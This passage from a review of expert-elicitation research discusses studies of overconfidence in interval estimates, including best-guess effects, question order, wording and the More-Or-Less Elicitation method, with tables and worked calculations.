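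Experiment 3 gives the clearest evidence that seeing a best guess did not explain the improvement. Block and Harper paired people so that one wrote the guesses and the other received them. Both saw the same numbers when they set their ranges, but the writers' hit rate was 42% and the receivers' was 27%.

The results contradict the idea that stating a central value makes overconfidence worse, but part of the anchoring account could still be right. In Experiment 5, people told to keep a guess in mind had the same hit rate as people who received no instruction to guess. This would happen if everyone silently makes a guess anyway, as Tversky and Kahneman supposed. It would also happen if participants ignored the instruction, and nobody can check a silent guess. Too little adjustment could also explain some of the remaining overconfidence, since even the people who wrote down a guess gave 90%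 ranges that missed the truth more than half the time.

### Why writing a guess might help

Block and Harper suggest that having to commit to a number makes people realise how little they know. To test this, they asked half the participants in Experiment 6 to rate their ability to estimate each quantity, from 1 (very poor) to 10 (very good), just before giving the range. The average rating was 4.3 among people with no guess. Writing a guess lowered it to 3.5, and reading someone else's guess raised it to 5.1.

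The ranges these same people gave fit the explanation less well. If low confidence in one's ability leads to wide ranges, the people who had written a guess should have given the widest, but their upper end was about 4.6 times the lower end, compared with 4.7 times in each of the other two groups. Their hit rate was only 5 points higher than the no-guess group's, whereas the difference was 10 points among participants who did not rate themselves.

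Rating their own ability might remind people how little they know, which would reduce the differences between the groups. Participants who gave ratings produced wider ranges on average. But among those who made no guess, the hit rate was 34% with the rating and 35% without it, so the extra width did not help them. With 25 people in each group, these results don't rule the explanation out, but they support it less than the wider ranges alone would suggest.

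People's wish to be informative would explain the main results equally well if writing down a guess satisfies that wish and leaves them free to give a wide range. A guess kept in mind should not widen ranges, because the reader never sees it, and neither should a guess supplied by someone else, because it is not the participant's own contribution. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people write a guess on a sheet and then throw the sheet away. If Block and Harper are right, participants' ranges should still widen, but the wish to be informative would be no reason to widen them.

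### Whether the guess has to come first

Block and Harper used paper booklets. Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008) point out in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)* that people can answer the questions in a booklet out of order. A participant could have given the range first and then filled in a guess near its middle, or gone back later to widen the range.

The main comparison is still valid despite this objection. The experiments assigned people at random to write a guess or not, so asking for one did reduce overconfidence, whatever order people answered in. The objection does weaken any claim that the guess must come first. But no group was told to write a guess after the range, so even if everyone had followed the instructions, the results would have shown only that adding a guess is better than leaving it out. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) directly compares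 asking for the guess before and after the range, and reports no effect on the calibration of the ranges.

In their own test, Welsh and colleagues showed 36 students at the University of Adelaide displays of 100 to 300 circles and asked how many there were. A computer unlocked each question only after the student had answered the one before. Under one method, students gave a minimum, a maximum and then their confidence that the range contained the true number. Under another, they gave a best guess first and then the same three answers. Each student judged ten displays with each method.

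The ranges contained the true number 27.1% of the time without a best guess and 23.8% of the time with one. Average confidence fell from 75.5% to 72.6%, so it exceeded the hit rate by about 48 percentage points without a guess and 49 with one. The ranges averaged 100 circles wide without a guess and 85 with one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

If all the judgements were independent, the 3-point fall in the hit rate would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, which would make a ten-point benefit like Block and Harper's unlikely. But the two studies differ in more than their control over order. The students in Adelaide chose a range and then said how confident they were, whereas Block and Harper's participants chose ranges to match a fixed probability. Each student also used every method, so those who had just stated best guesses for ten displays may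 have kept making them silently. The task was also hard, and the students' best guesses had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true number of circles.

Supplied numbers also had little effect on the width of ranges in this experiment. In a third method, after the student gave each range, the computer showed one value well below it and one well above it, both attributed to previous participants. The student could then revise the range. This resembles the SHELF challenge to the plausible range, but without a facilitator. The hit rate was 28.5%, hardly different from the 27.1% without this step. Welsh and colleagues suspect that some students realised the computer had invented the values.

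Other researchers have found effects in both directions. Selvidge in 1980 and Clemen in 2001 found a benefit from asking for a central value, as did Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson in a 1999 paper on question format and calibration. Russo and Schoemaker found in 1992 that an initial best guess narrowed people's ranges, as one would expect from anchoring. Block and Harper's finding held across their own experiments, but a facilitator cannot assume that a written guess will help with every kind of question.

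### Students and general knowledge

Most of Block and Harper's participants were psychology students, not experts in the quantities they estimated, such as the area of Singapore. Experts may have a different baseline level of overconfidence. Samson and Thomas (1986), in *Assessing probability distributions by the fractile method*, studied managers who stated quantiles and found that those with more managerial experience and more statistical expertise were better calibrated, and that training also helped. McKenzie and colleagues, however, found that information-technology professionals were about as overconfident as students. Neither study tested whether writing a best guess widens an expert's range.

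Block and Harper's results for familiar quantities give some idea of how writing down a guess might affect people who know a subject well. In two experiments, the hit rates for 50% ranges were 50% and 48% without a guess, so there was almost no overconfidence to remove. With a written guess, they were 58% and 53%. The difference from 50% could be chance, but a written guess might make a well-calibrated expert slightly underconfident.

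Experts in most elicitations also have to give a central value at some point, so a facilitator usually has to decide when to ask for it rather than whether to. In SHELF, experts give a median before the quartiles, the answers that matter most for overconfidence. In the four-step method, they give the whole range before the best guess. If the guess helps only when it comes first, SHELF gets that benefit and the four-step method does not, unless experts go back and widen their ranges.

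## Experiments that rearrange the low, middle and high questions

The most direct test of question order is to ask everyone the same questions and change only the sequence. Block and Harper did not do this. In the few experiments that reordered the questions, the width of people's ranges usually changed little. The clearest exceptions come from small samples, or from exercises in which the questioner supplied the numbers.

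### Three quantiles in six orders

In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Their first experiment compared two ways of getting an 80% range. Some ranges were given as a single estimate that people were 80% sure contained the answer. Others came from two separate estimates, a lower bound that people were 90% sure the answer exceeded and an upper bound that they were 90% sure it fell below. Each bound leaves out 10%, so the range between them should also contain the answer 80% of the time. The hit rate fell short of 80% by 41 percentage points for single ranges and by 23 points for separate bounds.

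On a normal curve, a range that holds 39% of the probability is 40% as wide as one that holds 80%, and a range that holds 57% is 62% as wide. So if people's knowledge was equally good in both cases, asking for the bounds separately made the ranges about half as wide again. Soll and Klayman suggest that people search their memory once for each bound, and that two searches turn up more varied evidence than one. The main cause of the overconfidence was that the ranges were systematically too narrow, though random error in their widths accounted for some of it.

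That experiment changed the number of questions but not their order. In the second, 30 students gave the 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 quantiles in all six possible orders. When students went from low to middle to high, the range between their outer answers contained the true value only 39% of the time. For the other five orders, it did so between 60% and 83% of the time.

If each student used one order, each figure is an average over only about five students, so the evidence against asking in ascending order is weaker than it looks. In the larger experiments described below, the standard deviation of hit rates between people was about 21 points. If Soll and Klayman's students varied as much, an average over five of them has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Chance alone would then produce roughly the spread seen among the other five orders. The 39% is harder to attribute to chance,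 although one of the six orders would have come last even if order had no effect.

Anchoring does not explain the pattern well either. If asking the middle question between the other two pulls the answers together, high-middle-low should have done about as badly as low-middle-high, but it did better.

The low-high-middle order is another problem for the anchoring account. Suppose a person's beliefs follow a normal curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10. They state the 0.10 quantile correctly at 37.2, but then move only 60% of the way from each answer to the correct value for the next question. In ascending order, they give 44.9 for the median and 55.6 for the 0.90 quantile, so the range between their low and high answers contains 61% of the probability. If the high question comes straight after the low one, they give 52.6 for the 0.90 quantile and the range contains only 50%.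 This kind of anchoring would make low-high-middle the worse order, but the students did better with it.

In the third experiment, 42 people gave the median before, between or after the two bounds. The position of the median had no overall effect, and the poor result for the ascending order did not recur. With so few people, the experiment could detect only a large effect. If each person used one position, the comparison between any two positions has a margin of error of about 16 points.

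The same experiment also found that asking for a median as well as the two bounds raised the hit rate from 51% to 59%. This is close to the gain of 9 to 12 points that Block and Harper found from having people write down a guess. But the improvement appeared in only one of the subject areas tested, so it may depend on the questions.

### The best estimate first or last

Mandel, Collins, Risko and Fugelsang ran a much larger test in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. In three online experiments, adults in Canada and the United States answered the questions of the four-step method. One group gave a best estimate first, then the lowest value, the highest value and their confidence in the range. The other group gave the best estimate last.

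Each person answered 18 questions that asked for percentages. A third were general knowledge, such as the percentage of an adult's bones that are in the head. The others were about the participants themselves, such as the percentage who had petted a cat in the last three days, so nobody could look up the answers. Mandel and colleagues rescaled every range to 80% confidence with the formula in the IDEA guide. The table gives the averages for the 550 people they analysed, with the best-estimate-first group before the slash and the best-estimate-last group after it.

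| Measure | Experiment 1a | Experiment 1b | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the range, in points | 42.0 / 42.7 | 43.6 / 41.4 | 38.6 / 41.9 |
| Stated confidence | 74.4% / 72.8% | 75.8% / 75.1% | 73.5% / 72.8% |
| Hit rate after rescaling to 80% | 62.4% / 67.6% | 67.5% / 67.1% | 60.5% / 64.3% |
| Average error of the best estimate, in points | 22.1 / 20.5 | 21.6 / 19.7 | 21.5 / 20.1 |

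None of the differences in width, confidence or hit rate was statistically significant, and pooling the three experiments shows that this was not because the samples were too small. The ranges differed in width by about 0.1 points, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so order changed the width by less than 10%. The hit rate was 2.5 points higher when the range came first, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. It is therefore just possible that asking for the range first raises the hit rate by 6 points, but asking for the best estimate first is unlikely to raise it by more than about 1 point.

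The anchoring argument predicts a bigger effect than this, unless people who start with the range already have a central value in mind. The results are also hard to reconcile with Block and Harper's. People in the range-first group had not yet written a guess when they set their ranges, much like Block and Harper's no-guess group, but they did no worse than people who had written one. The results may differ because these participants, unlike Block and Harper's, chose their own confidence level.

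Both groups were clearly overconfident, so there was plenty of overconfidence for a better question order to remove. The overall hit rates in the three experiments were 65%, 67% and 62%. The rescaling formula stretches ranges slightly too little, but for people who state about 74% confidence, this lowers the hit rate by only about two percentage points.

Order did affect the best estimates, which were about 1.7 points closer to the truth when the range came first (margin of error 1.0 point). The average error was about 22 points. Only one of the nine tests (three types of question in each of three experiments) was statistically significant, but all nine differences were in the same direction. Mandel and colleagues put the pooled effect at 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.45.

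They consider this gain too small to justify three extra questions if all anyone wants is a best estimate. In an earlier study, Mandel and two colleagues asked for four related probabilities and adjusted them to obey the rules of probability, which improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations. But when an elicitation needs a range anyway, the small gain requires no extra questions.

The reason the estimates improved is less clear. Hemming and colleagues attribute the improvement to thinking about extremes, which they say brings more evidence to mind. If so, people who set good ranges should have had especially accurate best estimates when the range came first. But the correlation between a person's hit rate and the error of their best estimates was −0.34 in the range-first group and −0.40 in the other, so the link was, if anything, weaker when the range came first.

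The layout of the questionnaire may also have affected the answers. People answered by moving sliders that started at the lowest value, zero. Those who gave their best estimate first had to drag the slider up and may have stopped too soon. Those who had already set a highest value had it as a second anchor, which may have raised their best estimate. This is speculation, but starting the sliders at random positions would test it.

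Mandel and colleagues analysed 42% of the 1,312 people who completed the three surveys. In the last experiment, 286 of 545 failed an attention check. The researchers also discarded any answer in which the best estimate lay outside the range, and dropped people who had too few usable answers left, who had scored lower on a short test of cognitive ability. The results therefore describe fairly careful respondents, which limits how far they extend. Exclusions made after random assignment can also distort a comparison if one order leads to more exclusions than the other, though the remaining groups were fairly similar in size, with 291 people giving the best estimate first and 259 giving it last.

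The percentage scale is a more serious limitation. Participants can see that it runs from 0 to 100, so they all have the same outer limits whichever question comes first, and a range that is already 40 points wide has limited room to widen. The cost of a dam or the volume of an oil field has no such upper limit. Someone who starts from a best estimate of these could be wrong by a factor of ten, and thinking about the extremes first might help more. The participants were also members of the public with no particular expertise, and their pay did not depend on how well they did.

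### Petroleum staff and football followers

Experts working on problems from their own field may respond differently. In *Cognitive Errors in Estimation*, Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg (2008) gave 56 oil and gas staff technical scenarios like those they might meet at work, and asked for ranges they were 80% confident contained the true values. The true values came from public data on real fields. Giving a best guess first made the staff more overconfident, as Tversky and Kahneman had predicted. Those who knew more about the particular quantities were no less prone to the bias.

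This experiment is the closest to a real elicitation, and its result contradicts Block and Harper's, but it is small. If the 56 participants had been in two equal groups and had varied as much as the online participants, the margin of error for the difference in hit rates would have been about 11 points. An experiment of that size can detect only a large effect, and it tends to overestimate any effect it detects. Like Block and Harper's work, it did not test a guess given after the range.

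Two of the same researchers, Bruza and Welsh, and their colleagues suggest in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (2011) that the conflict comes from round numbers. A person who knows little about a quantity might think in hundreds and give a range of 100 to 200. If asked for a best guess first, they would say 100 or 200, and their range would then have to extend to both sides of that number, widening to 0–200 or 100–300. An expert who thinks in smaller units would not have to widen the range this way, so any narrowing caused by anchoring would be visible.

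To test this, they recruited 307 psychology students for an online quiz on Australian football, followed by one on general knowledge. They randomly assigned students to give either an 80% range alone or a best guess and then a range. The table shows the average width of the ranges as a fraction of the true value, after trimming the most extreme results. For football, "high expertise" means students who rated their knowledge as at least average for Australia. For general knowledge, it means students whose confidence in their answers averaged at least 2 on a three-point scale, where 2 meant "I had a vague idea".

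| Quiz and group | Range only | Best guess first | Increase in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, low expertise | 0.110 | 0.176 | 60% |
| Football, high expertise | 0.041 | 0.074 | 80% |
| General knowledge, low expertise | 0.157 | 0.265 | 69% |
| General knowledge, high expertise | 0.109 | 0.150 | 38% |

Giving a best guess widened the ranges in every group, including the more expert ones. Bruza and colleagues conclude that it widened the novices' ranges more, but this depends on how the increase is measured. The absolute increase was larger for novices in both quizzes, but the increase relative to the original width was larger for the more expert students in the football quiz. The researchers found no difference between the groups in either quiz using a standard analysis of variance, but found one in both using a test they designed themselves, based on absolute differences.

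The football quiz results are also evidence against the round-number explanation. Most answers in that quiz did not end in a zero. Low-expertise students averaged about 0.3 final zeros per answer and high-expertise students about 0.17. Final zeros were two to three times as common in the general-knowledge quiz, so if rounding were the main cause, ranges should have widened much less in the football quiz. But high-expertise students' ranges widened more in the football quiz than in the general-knowledge quiz.

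Uneven dropout may also have exaggerated the effect. The football analysis included 150 students who gave only ranges and 113 who also gave guesses. If the groups started out equal, more people dropped out of the longer questionnaire, and those who finished it may have been people who give wide ranges anyway. Bruza and colleagues also measured width and error but not hit rates, so the wider ranges may not have been better calibrated. Their "experts" were students who claimed at least average football knowledge, or at least a vague idea of the general-knowledge answers, which is far less expertise than a petroleum engineer has. The experiment therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between the results from the oil and gas staff and those from Block and Harper's students.

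### Numbers from the questioner and numbers of one's own

Question order affected the answers in O'Hagan's census exercise. People who saw the question about 8 million Muslims before the question about 2 million gave higher probabilities to both. All the participants knew that only 18.8 million people had given an answer other than Christian, including no religion. They saw the second question only after answering the first, and could not go back.

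He ran the exercise in ten courses over four years, with British, Nordic and Italian groups. Each course allowed two comparisons, one for each probability. In 19 of the 20 comparisons, the people who saw the 8 million question first gave the higher average. Both comparisons went this way in nine of the ten courses, which would happen by chance at most about once in a hundred times.

The direction of the effect shows what people were anchoring on. Suppose a person says there is a 20% chance of more than 8 million, and is then asked about 2 million. If they started from 20% and adjusted too little, their second probability would be too low. But people who saw the 8 million question first gave higher second probabilities than the others, so the figure of 8 million must have influenced them more than their own previous answer.

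A questioner's number might shift an estimate more than the expert's own number does, for two reasons. People tend to assume that a question is sensible, so a participant may take "more than 8 million" as a hint that 8 million is realistic, whereas an expert's own lower bound only reflects what the expert already believed. A questioner's number can also be much further from those beliefs. If every anchor moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards itself, someone who believes the figure is 3 million moves by 100,000 after stating their own upper bound of 4 million, and by 500,000 after reading 8 million.

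O'Hagan relies on this distinction when he defends the order in SHELF, where the experts supply the first numbers. But his taxi exercise shows that people's own numbers can influence their later answers too, because participants set their second upper limit for the journey by moving up or down from their first.

Anchoring may not explain this result. If people cannot tell "95% confident" from "almost sure" when they see only one of them, they can at least learn from the second question which phrase is stricter, and they move their answer in the right direction. O'Hagan expects that they moved too little, but this cannot be checked from the exercise because nobody knows how far apart the two bounds should have been. The result also came from a single course, and the order effect may be limited to pairs of questions that people find hard to tell apart, unlike questions about a median and a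 lower bound.

A supplied number may also have less effect when people see it after forming their own answer. In the circle-counting experiment by Welsh and colleagues, students set a range before the computer showed them one value at 60% of their minimum and another at 140% of their maximum. Their final ranges averaged 105 circles wide, against 100 without this step, a difference that chance could easily explain. People in the census exercise, by contrast, read the number before they had formed an answer. The students also had reason to doubt that the values were genuine, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

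The oil and gas experiment also included supplied numbers. Heywood-Smith and colleagues found that these numbers could increase overconfidence as much as asking for a best guess first, by moving the whole range up or down. An 80% range on a normal curve holds only 60% of the probability if it moves by one standard deviation and keeps its width. A facilitator who mentions last year's figure as an example could therefore do more harm than one who asks the questions in a bad order.

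### Finance chiefs forecasting inflation

In *Order Matters*, Phillot and Rosenblatt-Wisch arranged for a quarterly survey of company finance chiefs in Switzerland to randomise the order of two questions about inflation two years ahead. For one question, respondents gave a single figure, the point forecast. For the other, they gave the probability that inflation would fall in each of eight intervals, from "−4% or less" to "more than 4%". The experiment ran from the end of 2014 to the third quarter of 2017, usually with over 100 firms replying each quarter.

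They then checked whether each person's point forecast was consistent with that person's own probabilities. Suppose someone gives 30% to the interval from −1% to 0%, 40% to 0–1%, 20% to 1–2% and 10% to 2–4%. If all the probability sat at the bottom of each interval, the mean would be

(0.3 × −1) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 0.1

and if it all sat at the top, the mean would be

(0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.1 × 4) = 1.2

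A point forecast between 0.1% and 1.2% is therefore consistent with the probabilities, and one of 2% is too high.

Among people who gave the point forecast first, 81.6% were consistent, compared with 75.3% of those who gave the probabilities first, a statistically significant difference. When the probabilities came first, most of the inconsistent forecasts were too high, with 20.8% of the group above their consistent range and 4.0% below it. When the point forecast came first, the errors were almost evenly divided, with 8.9% above and 9.4% below.

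Question order mainly affected the point forecasts and left the probabilities almost unchanged. If a person's own central value were a strong anchor, the probabilities should have shifted when the point forecast came first. Phillot and Rosenblatt-Wisch also found that the probabilities gave more accurate forecasts than the point forecasts did. Respondents could edit earlier answers, which would tend to hide an effect of order, so the true effect on the point forecasts may be larger than the survey shows.

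It is unclear why the point forecasts rose. The intervals included numbers as high as 4%, which might have pulled the forecasts up, but they also included numbers as low as −4%. Alternatively, people who have just described their expectations in detail may take a second question on the same subject as a request for something new.

In both the Swiss survey and the experiments by Mandel and colleagues, order affected the single figure more than the spread, but the results differ on which order is better. After thinking about the range, the North American participants gave more accurate best estimates, while the Swiss finance chiefs gave point forecasts that fitted their own probabilities less well. This may be because the North Americans had produced their own bounds, whereas the finance chiefs had read intervals chosen by someone else.

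### Quartiles

No published experiment seems to have changed the position of the quartiles in the question order. Soll and Klayman rearranged the 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 quantiles, and the other experiments changed the position of a best estimate relative to a range. More recent work has tended to study the order of whole topics. For example, Novella and Rascon Ramirez (2024), in *Question-order effects on judgements under uncertainty*, studied the order of questions about expectations and attitudes to risk in a Chilean survey.

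This gap matters for SHELF, which takes an expert's uncertainty from the quartiles but elicits them last, after the expert has stated three other numbers. The experiments on ranges suggest that those numbers have little effect, but people answer quartile questions differently. They divide an interval they have already stated into two equally likely parts, so each question depends on their earlier answers.

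A suitable experiment would have one group give the plausible range, the median and the quartiles, as in SHELF, and another give the median and quartiles before the range. If hit rates varied between people as much as they did in the online experiments, detecting a 5-point difference with 80% reliability would take about 280 people in each group, and a 10-point difference about 70. An online survey of the public could easily reach that many people. An experiment with experts would be much harder, since O'Hagan recommends four to eight for a SHELF workshop. With six experts in each, detecting a 5-point difference would take more than 90 workshops.

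## How the wording of range questions changes overconfidence

In the largest experiment on question order, asking for the range before the best estimate raised the hit rate by at most 6 points. Changing what the questions ask often has a much larger effect, though some of the gain may come only from wider ranges.

### The stated probability

People seem to pay little attention to the probability that a range question specifies. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, ran five experiments with general-knowledge questions. The ranges were about equally wide whether the instructions asked for high or low confidence, and whether they expressed it in numbers or words. People could be 50% confident or less in their "90%" ranges, and the ranges contained the right answer even less often than that.

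Jørgensen, in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, found the same with professionals. He paid 62 software developers their usual fees to estimate the work needed for a program that recommends running shoes. He asked one randomly chosen group for a range they were 98% confident in, and the other for an 80% range. The median width of the range was 0.44 times the most likely effort in the 98% group and 0.40 times in the 80% group.

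On a normal curve, a 98% range is 1.8 times as wide as an 80% range. Jørgensen puts the ratio at about 2.5 for software, based on the errors in two sets of past estimates. The 98% group should therefore have had a relative width of at least 0.7. With two groups of equal size, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.13, so chance can't explain the shortfall. It occurred even though the instructions defined 98% as 98 times out of 100 in similar situations.

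Jørgensen concludes that people ignore the confidence level, and that this explains narrow ranges better than overconfidence does. The two explanations are compatible. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants ignored the 90% in the question, but they were also overconfident, because their ranges contained the true value less often than even their own lower confidence figures implied.

If people give ranges of nearly the same width whatever the stated probability, measured overconfidence depends heavily on which probability the researcher chooses. Suppose someone's ranges contain the truth half the time at every stated probability. Their hit rate then falls short by 40 percentage points for 90% ranges, 20 points for 70% ranges and zero for 50% ranges. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which people were overconfident when giving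 90% ranges but not when giving ranges with lower stated probabilities. That pattern doesn't show that people understand 50% ranges better. Two question orders can be compared fairly only at the same stated probability.

### Separate bounds and improbable values

One way Teigen and Jørgensen got wider ranges was to ask separate "more than" and "less than" questions. One group gave both bounds, a second gave only a lower bound, and a third gave only an upper bound. The single bounds were farther apart than the bounds from people who gave both. In Soll and Klayman's study, asking for the bounds separately cut the shortfall by 18 points even though the same people answered both questions, so the benefit doesn't depend on using different people.

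Asking for each bound separately prompts a second search of memory. It may also weaken people's wish to be informative, because a single bound has no width and so can't look uselessly vague.

The other way was to ask for "improbable" upper and lower values. This makes people decide which values to exclude instead of which to include, so values they are unsure about stay inside the range. Suppose someone is confident that a river is between 400 and 600 kilometres long, and equally confident that it is not shorter than 250 or longer than 900. They may answer 400 to 600 when asked what to include, but 250 to 900 when asked what to exclude. SHELF's question about the plausible range is closer to the second kind, since experts choose bounds and would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them.

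### Judging a range instead of producing one

*Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) reports two experiments in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that a given range contained the true value, instead of producing the range themselves. The ranges were the same in both cases.

The three researchers had linked this difference to small samples in an earlier paper, *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003). As calculated earlier, a range from the lowest to the highest of four remembered cases contains the truth only 60% of the time. But if a facilitator supplies a range that contains 80% of all similar cases, an average of 3.2 of the four remembered cases will fall inside it, so the average judged probability will be 80%, which is correct.

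This argument works only if people don't judge a range using the same remembered cases that produced it. People who judge their own range immediately after producing it may find that everything they remember lies inside it. In a general-knowledge experiment by Welsh and colleagues, participants gave a minimum, a maximum and a best guess. They were on average 67% confident that their ranges contained the true value, but only 37% of the ranges did.

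Clausen (2017), in *Overconfidence and the MOLE*, found a much smaller gap. She asked 62 people in Australia to forecast football scores and showed them their ranges again at the end, without saying whose they were. Their average confidence was 67%, and the hit rates were 57% and 60% in two versions of the task. The delay may have helped people recall different evidence, but the questions also differed from those in the other experiment.

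In *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, Jørgensen proposes a way to use this in software projects. Someone other than the estimator picks minimum and maximum values that matter for the budget or the bid, and the estimator judges how likely the project is to exceed them. The drawback is that the estimator sees someone else's numbers first, as in O'Hagan's census exercise.

### Letting experts choose their confidence

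Teigen and Jørgensen also found that people were less overconfident when they assigned their own confidence level to a range. The four-step method therefore asks experts to state their own confidence in a range. In 2010, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared it with a three-step method, in which the researcher fixes the confidence level and experts give a low value, a high value and a best guess. The experts were less overconfident with the four-step method.

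Some of that benefit may come from the rescaling. Suppose an expert's range contains the truth half the time, whichever method the researcher uses. With three steps, the researcher treats it as an 80% range, so it falls short by 30 percentage points. With four steps, the expert might say they are only 70% confident, and the researcher would widen the range by a factor of 80/70. Assuming a normal distribution, the wider range would contain the truth 56% of the time, reducing the shortfall to 24 points. The expert's first three answers are no better, but the fourth tells the researcher how confident the expert is in the range, which the three-step method doesn't measure.

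In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked 123 health, ecology and biosecurity specialists the four-step questions, which begin with "Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?" They scored only the best guesses, which became more accurate after discussion, so their results don't show whether the ranges were well calibrated.

### Tertiles instead of quartiles

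Some practitioners think that experts are less overconfident when they give tertiles instead of quartiles, and Alpert and Raiffa's study suggests a possible reason. The range between the students' quartiles contained about a third of the true values, which is the right share for a range between tertiles. If the students had given the same numbers as tertiles, they would have been almost perfectly calibrated.

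The choice also changes the fitted curve. In the worked example at the start, quartiles of 42 and 60 implied a 90% range of 28 to 72. If the same two numbers were tertiles, the standard deviation would rise from 13.3 to 20.9 and the 90% range would run from 16 to 84.

The benefit depends on people giving similar numbers for both questions. This is plausible because the width of people's ranges hardly changes with the stated probability, but the experiments showing this did not ask people to divide a distribution into equally likely parts. If people moved their answers inwards by the right amount for tertiles, the fitted curve would be no wider than before. Settling this would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to one question or the other and compares the fitted curves with the true values.

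Tertiles also make the tails more sensitive to small mistakes. On a normal curve, the end of the 90% range is 3.8 times as far from the median as a tertile is, but only 2.4 times as far as a quartile. An error of one unit in each tertile's distance from the median therefore moves each end of the 90% range by almost four units.

### More-Or-Less Elicitation

Welsh and colleagues designed More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE) to reduce both anchoring and overconfidence. Nobody has to state a bound. Instead, a computer program asks for a series of comparisons:

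1. Someone other than the expert sets a starting range wide enough to include any reasonable answer.
2. The program picks two random values from the range and asks which is closer to the truth.
3. The expert chooses one and states a confidence in that choice, from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain).
4. If the expert is certain, the program removes all values closer to the rejected option. For example, someone who is certain that the truth is closer to 100 than to 200 has ruled out everything above 150.
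5. The program repeats the comparison until the expert has made ten, drawing new values from what is left of the range.

The values that remain form the final range. The program also calculates a best estimate from the choices the expert was not certain about. If the expert chooses 200 over 100 with 70% confidence, the estimate from that choice is 170, which is 70% of the way from 100 to 200. The program averages these estimates, ignoring comparisons between values the expert later ruled out.

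The table compares the hit rates with those from people who stated a minimum and maximum directly. Welsh and colleagues ran the first three experiments and Clausen ran the fourth.

| Task | Participants | Hit rate, direct questions | Hit rate, MOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of circles on a screen | 31 students | 22–27% | 85% |
| General knowledge | 60 students and members of the public | 37–39% | 72% |
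| Forecasts of prices and weather | 158 oil industry staff | about 75% | about 93% |
| Forecasts of football scores | 62 students and members of the public | 57–60% | 93–94% |

These gains are far larger than any reliable effect of question order, and larger than the effect of challenging people's ranges. In the general-knowledge experiment, one group had to imagine that the truth lay outside their range, say whether it was more likely to be above or below, and then revise both ends. This is close to the SHELF challenge. The hit rate was 39%, compared with 37% without this exercise. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error is about 9 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

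MOLE also reduced the effect of an anchor. In *Multiple anchors and the MOLE* (Clausen and Welsh, 2018), people said whether a football team would score more or less than a given number, which ranged from 20 to 300, before they forecast its score. Their direct estimates had a correlation of 0.27 with that number, compared with 0.02 for their MOLE estimates. The anchor had less effect on the direct estimates of people who followed football closely.

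The anchor hardly affected the width of the ranges. Clausen reports that direct ranges averaged 76 points wide with an anchor and 74 without. This supports Block and Harper's suggestion that an anchor can move a whole range without making it narrower.

But the MOLE has its own bias, because its estimates depend on the starting range. The football range was 0 to 300, with a midpoint of 150. The average score was 88, while estimates averaged 100 to 107 with direct questions and 123 to 124 with the MOLE. Someone who expects a score of 90 and must choose between 160 and 240 might pick 160 with 90% confidence. The program would record an estimate of 168, even though the person thinks both values are too high. The average error was 44 to 46 points with the MOLE and 35 to 40 with direct questions.

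### What a higher hit rate proves

Some of the MOLE's hit rates are weak evidence of what people knew. Each circle display had between 100 and 300 circles, and the MOLE ranges averaged 264 circles wide. A range of that width centred on 200 would always contain the right answer, even if the person had not seen the display. In the football experiment, the MOLE ranges averaged about 204 points wide. Every actual score was between 39 and 163, so a range from 0 to 204 would have contained them all.

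In the general-knowledge experiment, the starting range for two thirds of the questions ran from zero to either two or five times the true answer, so anyone who ruled nothing out gave a range that contained the true answer. The other questions had percentages as answers, so everyone knew the outer limits. On these, the MOLE ranges were overconfident by 20 points relative to people's own confidence in them, compared with 18 and 25 points for the two direct methods. But the starting range can't fully explain the MOLE's advantage, which was greatest when the range went up to five times the true answer.

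Repetition may explain part of the gain. In another experiment with circles, Welsh and colleagues had people give a minimum and maximum ten times for the same display, then combined the lowest minimum with the highest maximum. The combined range contained the true number 69% of the time when people made the ten attempts in a row, and 89% when the attempts were scattered among other displays. The MOLE's ranges contained the true number 91% of the time and took three minutes to produce, compared with 17 minutes for the scattered attempts.

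A good format should produce wide ranges where people know little and narrow ones where they know a lot. In Clausen's data, people with wider ranges tended to make larger errors, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.68 for direct questions and 0.61 and 0.67 for the MOLE. The MOLE made ranges wider but was no better at separating people who knew a lot from people who knew little.

The width of a range can also reflect a habit of using round numbers. The psychologists Yaniv and Foster proposed in 1995 that people use precise numbers to convey confidence and coarse ones to convey doubt. In the football quiz by Bruza and colleagues, students who used more final zeros gave wider ranges, with a correlation of 0.46. But final zeros had almost no correlation with error (0.07), so rounding was a poor guide to what the students knew. In the general-knowledge quiz, final zeros had a correlation of 0.58 with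 width and 0.24 with error. In both quizzes, the more expert students used fewer round numbers, and an analyst could easily mistake that precision for accuracy.

Researchers can take account of both width and accuracy in several ways. Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, recommends maximising informativeness subject to calibration, which means preferring the narrowest ranges among those with the right hit rate. Another approach is to combine the two in a single penalty. For an 80% range, the interval score, a standard scoring rule, is

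penalty = width + 10 × distance by which the range misses the truth

The second term is zero if the range contains the truth. People get the lowest average penalty by stating their real 0.10 and 0.90 quantiles, so they can't improve their score by always giving enormous ranges. The table shows the results for someone whose knowledge justifies a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Range given | Width | Hit rate | Average penalty |
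|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 12.8 | 48% | 44 |
| Correct width | 25.6 | 80% | 35 |
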